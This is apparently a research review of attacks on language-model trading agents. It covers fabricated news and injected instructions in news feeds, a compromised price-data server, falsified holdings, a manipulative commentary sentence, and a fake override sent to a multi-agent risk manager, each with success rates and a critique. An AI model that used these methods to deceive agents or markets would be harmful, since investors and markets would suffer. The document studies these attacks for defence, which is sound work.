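A second test, on the next trading day, varied the event instead of the technique. Wang and Saxena wrote false posts about seven kinds of event: corporate actions (such as takeovers), management changes and insider trading, regulation and lawsuits, earnings and analyst ratings, market structure, the wider economy, and market gossip. They ran 22 events three times on each stock, for 990 runs. Smaller follow-up tests bring the total to about 10,000 decisions.

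The number of separate situations is much smaller than 10,000. The two main tests cover 15 stocks on two days, and at a temperature of 0.1 a repeated run will usually return the same answer. Wang and Saxena account for this with their two strongest texts, which changed every decision on every stock, by treating the 15 stocks as the independent observations. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the share of stocks on which the attack works.

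The agent also ran ten times on each stock with no added text, and none of the 150 decisions changed. Small random changes in the share count are therefore unlikely to have been mistaken for successful attacks. In the main test, 95.1% of the successful runs changed the action, and the rest changed the order size by at least 67 shares.

The control leaves open whether any extra paragraph, even a harmless one, would have changed the agent's decisions. An experiment that Wang and Saxena ran for a different purpose helps answer this. They showed the agent posts written about Apple, Tesla or Amazon while it was deciding about another company. Only 7% of decisions changed, and none changed for 14 of the 18 pairs of companies. The agent's response evidently depends on which company a story is about. Most of the exceptions involved Nvidia, where news about another big technology company might reasonably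 matter.

### Why the agent resists orders but accepts false facts

Fabrications changed decisions about 4.5 times as often as instruction-style text did. Part of that gap exists because some of the instruction-style text told the agent to misuse tools. This agent has no tools, so those commands could not work as intended. Excluding them raises the rate for instruction-style text to 16.2% and lowers the ratio to 3.8.

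Wang and Saxena's explanation is that the operator has given the agent a goal and told it to use news in pursuing that goal. An order to drop the goal conflicts with those instructions, and the model usually follows the operator. A report that the chief executive is under arrest doesn't conflict with them, so the agent would have to doubt the report itself to reject it. The agent can check the report only against a price snapshot and the rest of the feed, and neither would normally contain anything about an arrest that supposedly happened overnight.

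This seems right, though incomplete. A filter that reads only the text would have a similar difficulty, since a false report can have the same wording as a true one.

The benchmark doesn't separate facts from orders as cleanly as the explanation does. The sample text for the selective evidence category includes an instruction to consider only the facts listed. Without that category, the average for the fabrications rises slightly, to 64%, so the comparison still holds.

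The agent's resistance to instructions varied by stock. Instruction-style text never changed a decision about Apple, Micron, Lumentum or Sandisk, but it changed 51.5% of decisions about Amazon and 53.5% about Nebius, a cloud-computing company. Those two stocks were also among the three most exposed to fabrications. The agent may have been close to a different decision on them that day, in which case almost any adversarial text would have changed the outcome. Wang and Saxena also wrote the instructions in advance and did not refine them against this agent, so an attacker who did could change more than 16% of decisions.

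Other researchers have reported lower success rates for false news. Na and colleagues' invented articles had a 21.8% success rate in their pipeline of several models. Wang and Saxena report that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, reached 26.67% on Bitcoin data, even though they refined their misinformation using the agent's responses. The agents, markets and definitions of success all differ, so these figures don't contradict the 61.7% rate. But they suggest that it describes this particular agent more than trading agents in general.

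### What the agent was about to do

On the day of the main test, the agent's clean decisions were to buy five of the stocks (Exxon Mobil, Devon Energy, Micron, Lumentum and Sandisk) and hold the other ten. Fabrications changed 68% of the hold decisions and 48% of the buy decisions. The fake indicator panel changed 91% of the hold decisions and 12% of the buy decisions.

Wang and Saxena say the panel can create a trade where the agent had planned none, but can't contradict a purchase that the real indicators already justify. However, they describe the panel as a bullish readout, meaning that it points to a rising price, so it supports a purchase. An agent that was already about to buy still buys after reading it, and the attack scores as a failure because the decision hasn't changed. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of whether a buying agent can recognise false indicators. A panel that pointed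 to a falling price would be a better test.

False events show the opposite pattern, succeeding 69% of the time against a planned hold and 100% of the time against a planned purchase. The examples Wang and Saxena describe are bad news, which gives an agent that planned to buy a reason to cancel. Of the two texts that changed every decision, one reports the arrest of the chief executive, and the other reports the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue.

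Their perfect score also includes the ten stocks that the agent planned to hold, where the attack's effect is less clear. A change from "hold" to "sell" counts as a success, but the agent had no shares to sell, and its instructions describe selling only as a way to close a position. Depending on the account, a broker would either reject such an order, leaving the portfolio unchanged, or treat it as a short sale, which is a bet on a falling price.

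The same problem affects the comparison of events. False reports of good earnings changed 71% of decisions, while false reports of bad earnings changed only 22%. The good-news version was more effective in every matched pair. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the empty account, since an agent without shares can buy on good news but often can't act on bad news.

A follow-up on five stocks tested how owning shares affected the result. Eight attacks had changed 58% of the agent's decisions when it owned nothing. Once it owned the stock, they changed none, whether the position was in profit or at a loss. This was because the agent already chose to sell in every case without an attack, so a false alarm could not change its decision, and not because it had become harder to fool. The benchmark therefore can't measure the most obvious danger, which is an owner selling in panic. The agent with 50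 shares of Norvale would have scored 0% here. Selling winning and losing positions alike also seems strange for a trend follower.

When the false events changed a decision, they usually changed it in the way the attacker wanted. In the second test, 543 of 990 runs counted as successes, and 474 of those ended in the intended purchase or sale. In another 60, bad news turned a planned purchase into a hold, which still helps an attacker who wants less buying. Counting only the intended purchases and sales lowers the success rate from 55% to 48%, though the two ways of counting can differ by much more.

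The success of the attacks depended heavily on one line in the operator's instructions. Wang and Saxena's aggressive setting requires the agent to take a position whenever the trend is clear, while the conservative setting allows it to trade only with high confidence. Across five stocks, attacks changed 70% of decisions under the aggressive setting, 55% under a medium one and 28% under the conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent planned to hold. On the two it planned to buy, 70% of attacks still succeeded, so instructing the agent to be cautious about starting trades did not make it more careful about the news behind them.

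### A named source and a sense of urgency

Some false events changed far more decisions than others. A rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, and rumours of a friendly takeover changed 78%. Vague gossip that a stock was gaining momentum changed only 29%, and gossip that it was heading for collapse changed 22%. Regulatory news seems too broad a category to tell an operator which stories to check first. Wang and Saxena recommend prioritising checks on anything that resembles it, because it had the highest average, at 67%, but one false story in that category, about an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, changed just 29%.

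To find out which features made a false report convincing, they changed one feature at a time in five of their texts. For the story about the arrested chief executive, removing either the source or the sign of urgency cut success from 100% to 0%. Phrases such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced success by 60% to 80%, and the length of the text made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility rather than to evidence it could verify.

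That conclusion rests on very little data. Wang and Saxena tested each of the five texts on one stock, with five runs per wording, and the fall from 100% to 0% concerns only one claim. At low temperature, five runs on the same stock nearly repeat one another. The abstract presents the result as a general property of false events, which this test is too small to support.

The edits may also have changed more than the style. Wang and Saxena treat "trading halt" as a source, but a halt, which is an exchange's decision to stop trading in a stock, is itself an event and a strong sign that something serious has happened. Phrases such as "this morning" indicate that the news is fresh, whereas an undated arrest could be years old. A careful human trader would also give more weight to a report with a source and a date, so the agent's main problem is that it can't check either one.

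Other results suggest that wording matters less consistently than this test implies. Wang and Saxena's printed example of a takeover rumour is worded as unconfirmed, yet such rumours were among the most successful texts. They also mention a contrary finding by Lu and Zhang (2026), who placed invented articles in a news collection used by forecasting models. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, the claimed publisher did not change the effect.

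When Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the feed alongside the false report, the attack still succeeded in all 60 runs across three stocks. The extra headlines came from a pool of 12 items about the wider economy, so none disputed the false report. In 2013, a feed would have contained AP's denial about four minutes after the hoax. An agent that checks the news once an hour might well see both together, and its decision could then be quite different. Wang and Saxena leave tests with contradictory reports about the same company to future work.

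### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest texts on the larger GPT-4o, using five stocks and running each test three times. Overall success fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with GPT-4o. Two false events still changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions, while the fake indicator panel and the false agreement changed none. Wang and Saxena say GPT-4o detected that the panel and the agreement contradicted the real indicators in its input.

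The results support this account only modestly. Each of those two texts was tested in 15 runs per model. The fake panel changed three of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and none of GPT-4o's, so its "collapse" on GPT-4o is a difference of three decisions. If stronger models were better at comparing indicators, GPT-5 should also have resisted the panel at least as well as GPT-4o, but the panel changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions.

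GPT-5, a reasoning model like o3, had an overall rate of 45%, almost the same as GPT-4o's. The two false events changed none of its decisions on the two stocks it planned to hold. On the other three, they changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions, depending on the stock, and about 72% across the three. Wang and Saxena count the unchanged decisions as a narrow form of resistance. But GPT-5 may only have understood that it had nothing to sell, so holding was correct whether or not it believed the news.

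GPT-5's 45% is also harder to interpret than the figure for GPT-4o-mini. Users can't lower GPT-5's temperature, so Wang and Saxena used its most common decision across three clean runs as the reference. They report no test of how often GPT-5's decisions change without an attack, so some of the changes they counted may be random.

Wang and Saxena ran a further experiment on four inexpensive or mid-priced models from three companies. In earlier tests, the false item had come at the end of the news and was labeled as adversarial. Fake news in real markets has no such label, so they also placed the item first, as an ordinary headline.

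| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the labelled content, which changed none of its decisions in 108 runs, but the same content without the label changed nearly half. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because a model that often changed its decisions on its own would have changed some in the labelled runs too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label, which is the obvious explanation, from that of the item's position, which changed at the same time. The tests used three stocks and the 12 texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the table shows whether selected attacks carry over to other models, not a typical success rate for any of them.

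Some newer models have also failed tests of this kind. A month before the benchmark appeared, Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position in a stock (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). All three sold the whole position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the false press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. These tests show how models react when they already own the stock, which the larger benchmark could not test, but they cover far fewer texts.

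There appears to be no published test of fabricated news on the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence is *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026), which tested a different skill, telling new and important financial news from repeats and trivia. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated 1.0% of the unimportant items as new and important, compared with 14.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 24.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that does well on this test will ignore more stale stories, but that skill gives it no reason to reject a competent hoax, which would be new and important if true.

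### What the victims gained and lost

Wang and Saxena ran a backtest on six stocks over two months to see how changed decisions affect an account. The agent started with $10,000 in cash and could borrow another $10,000. It used only information available at the previous close, and its orders went through at the next opening price.

A single false item made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 better off after a bullish item and $125 better off after a bearish one. Rizvani and colleagues found an average loss of more than three percentage points from one day of altered headlines, but they used a different system, a portfolio of ten stocks, and a much longer test. Wang and Saxena say market noise dominates the result of any one forced trade.

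They then repeated the false news throughout the period. The next table shows how much the attack changed the account's final value and its maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from the account's peak. Changes in drawdown are in percentage points.

| Stock | Bullish campaign | Change in drawdown | Bearish campaign | Change in drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 | +$45 | −1.5 |
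| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
| **Mean** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9** | **−$309** | **−4.1** |

Accounts targeted by the bullish campaign ended $1,309 richer on average, or $590 without Micron. The false news repeatedly led the agent to buy stocks that mostly happened to rise, and the same purchases would have lost money in a falling market. The attack also added risk, which shows in the larger drawdowns. On Microsoft, the account gained $503, but its largest drawdown was 16.7 points deeper than without the attack.

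The bearish campaign had the opposite effect. It kept the agent out of rising stocks and cost it $309 on average, but made its worst falls smaller. An attack can therefore have a high success rate without causing the victim a predictable loss, and an owner who looks only at the balance might think a hijacked agent is doing well.

Posting one false item may cost an attacker almost nothing, but deceiving a single agent would also earn very little. Each bullish item made the agent buy about $16,000 of stock, or 80% of its available money. Someone who knew this in advance could buy first and sell to the agent at a slightly higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate that one agent's order would move the price of a thinly traded stock enough to cost the agent $5 to $20, and less for the larger companies in the backtest. Taking that money would require capital and a brokerage account, which the attacker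 in their study doesn't have.

### Would many agents trade together?

One fabricated post could move a price sharply if it reaches thousands of agents on the same feed. Wang and Saxena expect those agents to react alike, partly because they run on a small number of models. Human traders tend to disagree about a piece of news, so some are willing to buy what others are selling. If the agents all react the same way, their orders arrive together, with too few traders to take the other side.

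The benchmark did not measure this, because every run involved one agent and the backtest assumed that its orders had no effect on prices. The main evidence is that the same selected texts changed the decisions of four models from three companies between 46% and 72% of the time. Those averages show that the models share a weakness, but not how often they would make the same trade on the same post.

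Some of the benchmark's other results weaken the argument. The agent's response depended heavily on what it owned, what it was about to do and how cautious its instructions were, and real customers differ in all three. A false report of an arrest might make one agent cancel a purchase and another sell, while a third was already selling. Agents also check the news at different times, and those that check later may see a correction. A serious false event would probably overcome more of these differences than a vague rumour, but the benchmark can't show how many.

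Other work makes the shared reaction more plausible. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) treats correlated errors as a structural consequence of shared models, and considers how these errors can build up when agents respond to a market they are also changing. In their September paper, Wang and Saxena cite Ross and colleagues, who found that language-model traders mispriced assets together when they read the same misleading commentary, and that more capable models acted more alike.

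Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in that earlier paper, using decisions they had measured from the three newer models. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. US exchanges pause trading when a large stock's price moves too far, but this pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

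The simulation shows what could happen if agents received the same news and acted at nearly the same time. It doesn't show that customers' agents would do so, because the shared headline and the common cycle are part of the set-up. The number 400 also has no direct meaning outside the simulated market. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, according to the same paper. If 150,000 accounts each spent the backtest's $20,000 on the same stock after the same post, the orders would total about $3 billion. The real figure depends on how much money the accounts hold and how many of them read the same sources, neither of which the papers measure.

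Trading programs have sold all at once before. After the 2013 hoax, Hunsader said that the market had already lost its diversity of traders, and he compared the programs to lemmings. But by his account, those programs were mostly following the price after people had started to sell. Agents that read the news themselves could start selling without waiting for others to sell first.

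## Altered prices, indicators and number formats

Trading agents read numbers as well as news, and an attacker can use numbers to mislead them in three ways. He can give the agent a false value, such as a price of $38 for Norvale when the stock trades at $40. He can keep the true value but change how it is presented, for instance by writing it in words or adding a remark about weak demand. Or he can place real orders that move the price or make demand look stronger than it is.

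Only the first two change the agent's input without changing the market. An operator can catch a false value by comparing it with a second data source, but that doesn't help against real orders, because every source correctly reports the same misleading market. Real orders also put the attacker's money at risk and may be illegal. In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand, often planning to cancel them before they are filled. The fake indicator panels that Wang and Saxena posted as text belong with fabricated news, since the agent still received the real indicators.

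### How five cents can change a decision

Suppose the agent's instructions are to buy Norvale when its latest price is above its five-day average. The previous four closing prices were $40.20, $40.00, $39.80 and $40.10, and the latest price is $39.98.

| Price the agent receives | Five-day average | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $39.98 (true) | $40.016 | Don't buy |
| $40.01 (3 cents too high) | $40.022 | Don't buy |
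| $40.03 (5 cents too high) | $40.026 | Buy |

An error of five cents, or 0.125%, is enough to trigger a purchase. If the true price had been $39.50, the attacker would have needed to add 53 cents. The attacker therefore benefits from waiting for a day when the price is already close to the threshold.

A neural network also has points at which its decision changes, but they depend on many inputs at once. An attacker can spread the change across all of them, so that each alteration is too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) tests this on trading programs built with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The simpler program read the last ten minutes of prices and chose whether to buy a share, wait or sell. The attacker intercepts the prices on their way to the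 program and substitutes slightly different ones, which is evasion. The paper argues that interception is realistic by citing a security review in which 64% of the trading applications examined used unencrypted channels for logins and trading data. That review covered applications for human traders and is now old.

Calculating a new change for every price would be difficult in a live market. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) avoids this by using a single prepared pattern that the attacker can add to the data stream at any time. The pattern fooled three trading algorithms on later market data, including in tests where the attacker did not know the model. In Rizvani and colleagues' earlier attack on a price forecaster, the attacker could interfere only for a limited time. Their review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 found only six on adversarial manipulation of trading systems,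 so there was little research in this field even before language models arrived.

### Attacks that use real orders

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who has no access to the data stream but places orders on the exchange, which then publishes them to everyone. The victim model predicts the price movement over the next ten seconds from the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each price. Its input is the average of the ten best buying and selling prices, weighted by the number of shares on offer at each.

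For example, if an order book contains only offers to buy 100 shares at $39.99 and to sell 100 at $40.01, the weighted average price is $40.00. An attacker who offers to buy another 300 shares at $39.99 lowers the average to $39.994, although nobody has traded and neither price has changed. He would have to buy the shares if somebody accepted his offer.

Goldblum and colleagues found that their search for effective adversarial orders sometimes produced spoofing patterns that human manipulators use. But the models they attacked chose the right one of three outcomes only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the results are weak evidence about the models that trading firms run.

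Manipulating a price through real trades has the same goal as supplying a slightly false one. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) describes a manipulator who buys and later sells, hoping that other traders will react to the price movement he causes. He wants the smallest movement that works, because a large one is expensive and easy to notice. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023), the adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning trader that learns to mislead its victim by trading in the same simulated market.

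### False prices through a hijacked tool

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) attacked an "adaptive" language-model agent, which decides for itself which tools to call, and a "procedural" one, which always goes through analysis, decision and execution in that order. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US technology and other Nasdaq stocks in a fee-free replay of October 2025.

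The paper divides an agent into four parts: market intelligence, strategy, portfolio records, and trade execution. It reports five attacks on the first three parts and none on execution. In the attack that falsifies prices, a compromised MCP server replaces the service that supplies the agent with prices and social-media posts. The server behaves normally until a chosen date, then returns false data in the usual format. The agent cannot check where the data came from.

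| Date | Prices the agent received | What its log recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October | Microsoft $200 and Apple $100, down about 60% | Bought 5 Microsoft and 9 Apple shares, with $739 left in cash |
| 23 October | Microsoft $520.54, Apple $258.45 | Sold everything, leaving $5,667.75 in cash |
| 24 October | Stable at the higher level | Still held 9 Apple shares, with $3,352.95 in cash |

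On the third day, the agent's account of its portfolio no longer matched its actual holdings. It had sold the nine Apple shares the day before, but now decided to hold them and wait. The two versions of the portfolio had almost the same total value, $5,689 and $5,668, so an owner who checked only the total would probably not have noticed the discrepancy.

Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination brought on by the rapid price changes. But their description of the third day's input mentions a portfolio reconciliation that showed the agent had kept some of its holdings. If the agent received that reconciliation, it may have repeated a false record instead of inventing one.

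The agent could not have made the profit in the log at a real broker. Going by the percentages Yan and colleagues give, Microsoft had been trading at about $513 and Apple at about $250. At those prices, the shares would have cost about $4,800, and the agent had $2,639. An order to buy Microsoft at no more than $200 would have gone unfilled. False prices can make an agent trade at a bad moment, but they don't lower the market price. Yan and colleagues report how the agent reacted to this attack, but not how the attack changed its return over the month.

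### False holdings and the largest losses

They do report returns for the other four attacks. All figures in the next table are percentages, listed first without the attack and then with it.

| What the attacker changed | Adaptive: return | Adaptive: drawdown | Procedural: return | Procedural: drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News about selected stocks | 11.59 → 5.26 | 4.67 → 4.92 | Not given → 5.83 | Not given → 0.99 |
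| The operator's instructions | 7.81 → 0.89 | 2.33 → 8.12 | 0.91 → 0.57 | 1.59 → 1.83 |
| Saved records of past trades | 7.81 → 1.88 | 2.33 → 3.41 | 0.99 → −0.17 | 1.53 → 1.74 |
| Holdings reported to the agent | 7.81 → 9.83 | 2.33 → 3.12 | 0.91 → −61.02 | 1.59 → 91.97 |

The last attack falsifies one number, the agent's reported holding of a stock. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero, so it kept buying a stock it already owned. Its return rose, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger and more concentrated positions. The procedural agent always saw a positive holding, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, so the agent's short position grew while the market rose. On average, its positions were worth almost six and a half times the account. A real broker would normally have stopped the selling much earlier.

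The account that lost 61% still had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, which investors would usually consider good. This common measure of performance divides average return by volatility. The account's value swung so widely that its average periodic return could be positive even though it lost most of its money.

This attack doesn't depend on a weakness in the language model. The agent applied a sensible rule to a false number, as a ten-line program with the same rule would have done. Yan and colleagues kept the true holdings in a separate file throughout, so comparing that file with the agent's input would have revealed the fault on the first day.

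Three of the five attacks require access inside the operator's system, because the attacker has to rewrite the standing instructions, edit the files in which the agent keeps its trading history, or alter the software that reports its holdings. The paper calls the first of these prompt injection, although the text comes through the operator's own instructions rather than an untrusted source. An attacker with that much access may well be able to place orders directly, though corrupted input might go unnoticed for longer.

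An outsider could plant the fake news or hijack the price tool, but either attack would take more than a public account. Yan and colleagues replaced genuine news about the selected stocks, which requires control of the news feed. To hijack the price tool, the attacker needs to run or compromise a server that the agent uses. Where the broker supplies prices and positions, as in Robinhood's arrangement, the easiest method may be to persuade the customer to connect another source of market data.

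The returns are less reliable than the mechanisms. They cover one month, and Yan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much an agent's return varies by chance. Rewriting the procedural agent's instructions reduced its return by 0.34 percentage points, or $17. Yan and colleagues conclude that this agent resisted fake news because its 5.83% return was close to the result without the attack. But they don't give that result, and the agent's other two runs without an attack returned only 0.91% and 0.99%. If those are the right comparison, the fake news increased its profit about sixfold.

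### The same numbers in a different form

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether presentation alone can change a decision. Their agents set the price of a consumer product rather than trade securities. Two or three simulated firms compete for 300 rounds, each using a language model that sees recent prices and its own profits. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the production cost of $1.00 per unit, and the formula that determines demand.

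One firm's model receives an edited version of the market data, and the others receive the original. Lee and Park tried three kinds of edit:

- Number format, with seven versions. A rival's price of 1.47 might appear as "147 cents" or in words.
- Order, with five versions that rearrange the firms in the list.
- Commentary, with six sentences. One is "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

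Demand never changes. Most of the format edits preserve the information, but rounding to one decimal place removes some, and showing four decimal places can add some. The commentary adds a claim, but the demand formula gives the model reason to ignore it.

The sentence about stagnation had the largest effects. Lee and Park report profits on an index, where 0 is what two firms earn if each sets its best price against the other and 1 is what they earn if they act together as a monopoly. The next table converts their results for two-firm markets into average profit per firm per round, in cents. An index value of 0 equals 22.3 cents, and 1 equals 33.7 cents.

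| Model | Original data | With the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 22.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 20.6 | −21.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | −21.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.7 | −23.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2.3 | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1.1 | 0.6 |

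All twelve models are small or old by current standards. Three lost more than 20 cents per round, close to the worst possible result in this simulation, where the lowest allowed price is $0.50. They sold for far less than the $1.00 cost given in their instructions.

Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. The table supports this, but the models are hard to compare because some earned very little to begin with. Gemma-2 27B appears almost immune because it was earning about a cent and had little to lose unless it sold below cost. The same applies to the two largest Qwen models.

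The edit would also have hurt the attacker, who runs the competing firm. In two-firm markets, the competitor's price cut was 83% to 99% as large as the target's. Lee and Park don't claim that anyone could profit from this or that companies are doing it.

To check that the wording mattered and not just the extra line, neutral sentences were inserted in the same place for three of the small models. None of the nine individual comparisons showed a statistically significant change, while the stagnation sentence significantly lowered profits in all three models. A pricing program that follows a fixed formula was unaffected, but this control adds little because the program never reads the sentence.

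### How much number formats matter

The evidence on format and order is weaker. Writing the competitor's price in words raised average profits in Qwen-2.5 7B's market from 2.3 to 17.5 cents, so an edit meant to disrupt the target can also help it. The same edit appeared to lower GPT-4o-mini's profit from 29.1 to 19.5 cents and left GPT-4o's roughly unchanged. Listing firms by price appeared to lower GPT-4o's profit from 29.3 to 21.6 cents. Both drops could be due to chance, because each condition had five runs and the results varied widely between them.

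Two results suggest caution about the smaller effects. In a two-firm market, one of the five orderings is identical to the original, so it should make no difference. But with that ordering, Qwen-2.5 7B's profits rose from 2.3 to 5.7 cents, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Llama-3.1 8B's baseline also varied. Without an edit, it earned 8.7 cents per round in the main experiment and 31.3 cents in the control experiment. Its average with format edits was 23.3 cents, which is a gain over the first baseline and a loss from the second. The stagnation sentence lowered profits sharply in both experiments, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

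Lee and Park's most effective defence, which removed the commentary and converted some of the number formats back, raised GPT-4o's profit from 0.8 to 23.2 cents. Limits on the price, including a minimum equal to the cost, raised it only to 4.0 cents. A minimum at cost prevents a firm from selling at a loss but still allows it to make no profit.

Removing commentary is less clearly a good choice for a trading agent than for Lee and Park's agents. Theirs had an exact description of how demand worked, so a vague remark about it should not have changed their prices. A trading agent has no formula for Norvale's value, and a genuine remark about weakening demand could be useful. The format and order edits apply more directly to trading, since $40 is the same price however the data provider writes it.

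### Do agents use the prices they receive?

An attack on prices can work only if the agent pays attention to them. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, found signs that many models don't. One part of their benchmark has models trade cryptocurrencies on real historical data at four levels of manipulation:

- *Baseline* uses the original prices.
- *Noisy* adds random price errors with a standard deviation of 2%, and occasional spikes to three times the normal trading volume.
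- *Meta* combines noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which the price briefly moves past a level that traders watch.
- *Adversarial* adds false signals aimed at common indicators, such as moving averages that cross.

Yuan and colleagues give each model a score from 0 to 100 that combines return (35%), the Sharpe ratio (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and a penalty for drawdown (15%). They don't publish the returns themselves.

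| Model | Baseline | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven other models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The seven models in the last row range from the small Qwen3-8B to Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second in the benchmark overall, yet their scores were almost the same at every level. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held. If so, false signals didn't affect them only because they weren't responding to real signals either. This explanation seems likely, since it's hard to see why such different models would otherwise score so similarly, but counting their trades would confirm it or rule it out.

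The levels don't get steadily harder. Four of the five other models scored higher on the adversarial level than on the original prices, and all five scored lowest on plain random noise. Gemma3-27B lost 28 points with noise, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that it reacts strongly to prices. But each model ran only once, and the crypto section has only six tasks, so part of that drop may be chance.

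Yuan and colleagues apply the changes to the historical prices but don't say whether the agent's trades execute at the altered prices or the original ones, so it is also unclear which kind of manipulation the benchmark simulates. It tests the effect of false data only if trades execute at the original prices. Otherwise, the agent is trading in a different market in which its data are correct, and a false breakout could earn it real profits.

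Yuan and colleagues also conclude that extended reasoning has no effect on trading, because it raised the crypto score by only 0.3 points. They tested this on Qwen3-32B, one of the seven models that probably traded very little, so the result is weak evidence about how extended reasoning affects models that do trade.

The agent in TradeTrap did use its prices, buying when they fell and selling when they rose, but nothing in its log shows it questioning whether Microsoft could have lost 61% of its value in a day. Lee and Park's agents are harder to classify, since they had all the figures they needed and still changed their prices because of one sentence. None of the three studies changed a single price in small steps while keeping everything else the same. That would show how large an error must be to change an agent's decision, and whether a large enough error makes the agent doubt the data.

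## False signals passing through teams of trading agents

In a team like the one that Na and colleagues attacked, a false headline has to get past several language models to become an order. The team follows a widely used design from *TradingAgents* (2024), which copies the division of work in a trading firm:

- *Analysts* each read one kind of material, such as prices, news, social media or company accounts, and write a report on it.
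- *Researchers* debate the reports, one arguing for buying and the other against.
- A *trader* turns the debate into a proposed order.
- A *risk manager* checks the proposal against limits on the account's exposure. In Na and colleagues' version, it also makes the final decision.

Each agent's report becomes part of the next agent's input, so a false item can influence models that never saw the original. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading designs in their earlier paper, and 10 of them pass messages between agents.

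### Four ways to combine the reports

Suppose the false report about Norvale's licence reaches only the news analyst, which recommends selling. The market and social-media analysts have seen nothing unusual and recommend holding. The outcome depends on how the system combines the three reports:

- In a *chain*, each agent reads what the previous one wrote. By the time the warning gets to the trader, it may have become "reported suspension, unconfirmed".
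- With a *central aggregator*, one agent reads all three reports and weighs them. It may well decide that a lost licence matters more than two uneventful reports.
- In a *debate*, the analysts read and answer one another, so the news analyst may persuade the others or be persuaded.
- In a *vote*, holding wins by two to one, however serious the news is.

The other agents would also outvote the news analyst if it alone had noticed a genuine suspension. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes a trade-off between the speed of voting and the quality of debate. It also describes giving more weight to agents with a good record, but an attacker would then know which agent to mislead.

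### Attacks on each role

Na and colleagues attacked all four roles in a system built on GPT-4.1, which used a smaller version of the model for its analysts. The test covered Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple on 61 trading days in the first quarter of 2026. All the data were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training.

The rates below cover only days on which the clean decision differed from the attacker's target.

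| Attack | Assumed access | Target: sell | Target: buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False articles for the news analyst | Web content | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Commands in posts for the social-media analyst | Web content | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| A researcher that argues one side whatever the evidence | An agent's prompt | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| A trader that does the opposite of what the analysis supports | An agent's prompt | 18.0% | 13.8% |
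| A fake override for the risk manager | An agent's prompt | 95.5% | 98.9% |

An outsider could attempt only the two attacks that use web content. Even those would require more than a public account, because they involve altering existing articles and Reddit posts. An outsider can publish new articles and posts but normally can't edit other people's.

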